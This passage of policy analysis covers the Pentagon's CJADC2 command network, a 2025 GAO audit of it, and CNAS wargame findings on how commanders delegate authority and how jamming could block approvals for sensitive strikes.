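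The Pentagon began its joint command network, CJADC2, in 2019 and has kept working on it. Sharp and Hacker (2023) list centralisation among their concerns about the network in *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*. *Defense Command and Control* (GAO, 2025), an April 2025 report by the U.S. government's audit office, concluded that further progress depended on a comprehensive framework. The audit suggests that the connections CSBA assumed for 2035 still needed much organisational work, though it can't show how forces would perform under jamming.

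Commanders who accepted loose methods in the CNAS games delegated freely against ground forces in Latvia or ships in the Taiwan Strait. But they kept much closer control of scarce weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and of attacks on Russian or Chinese territory, where a mistake could widen the war. A mosaic force could respect that preference by requiring fresh approval for such attacks, but jamming could then stop them by blocking the approval.
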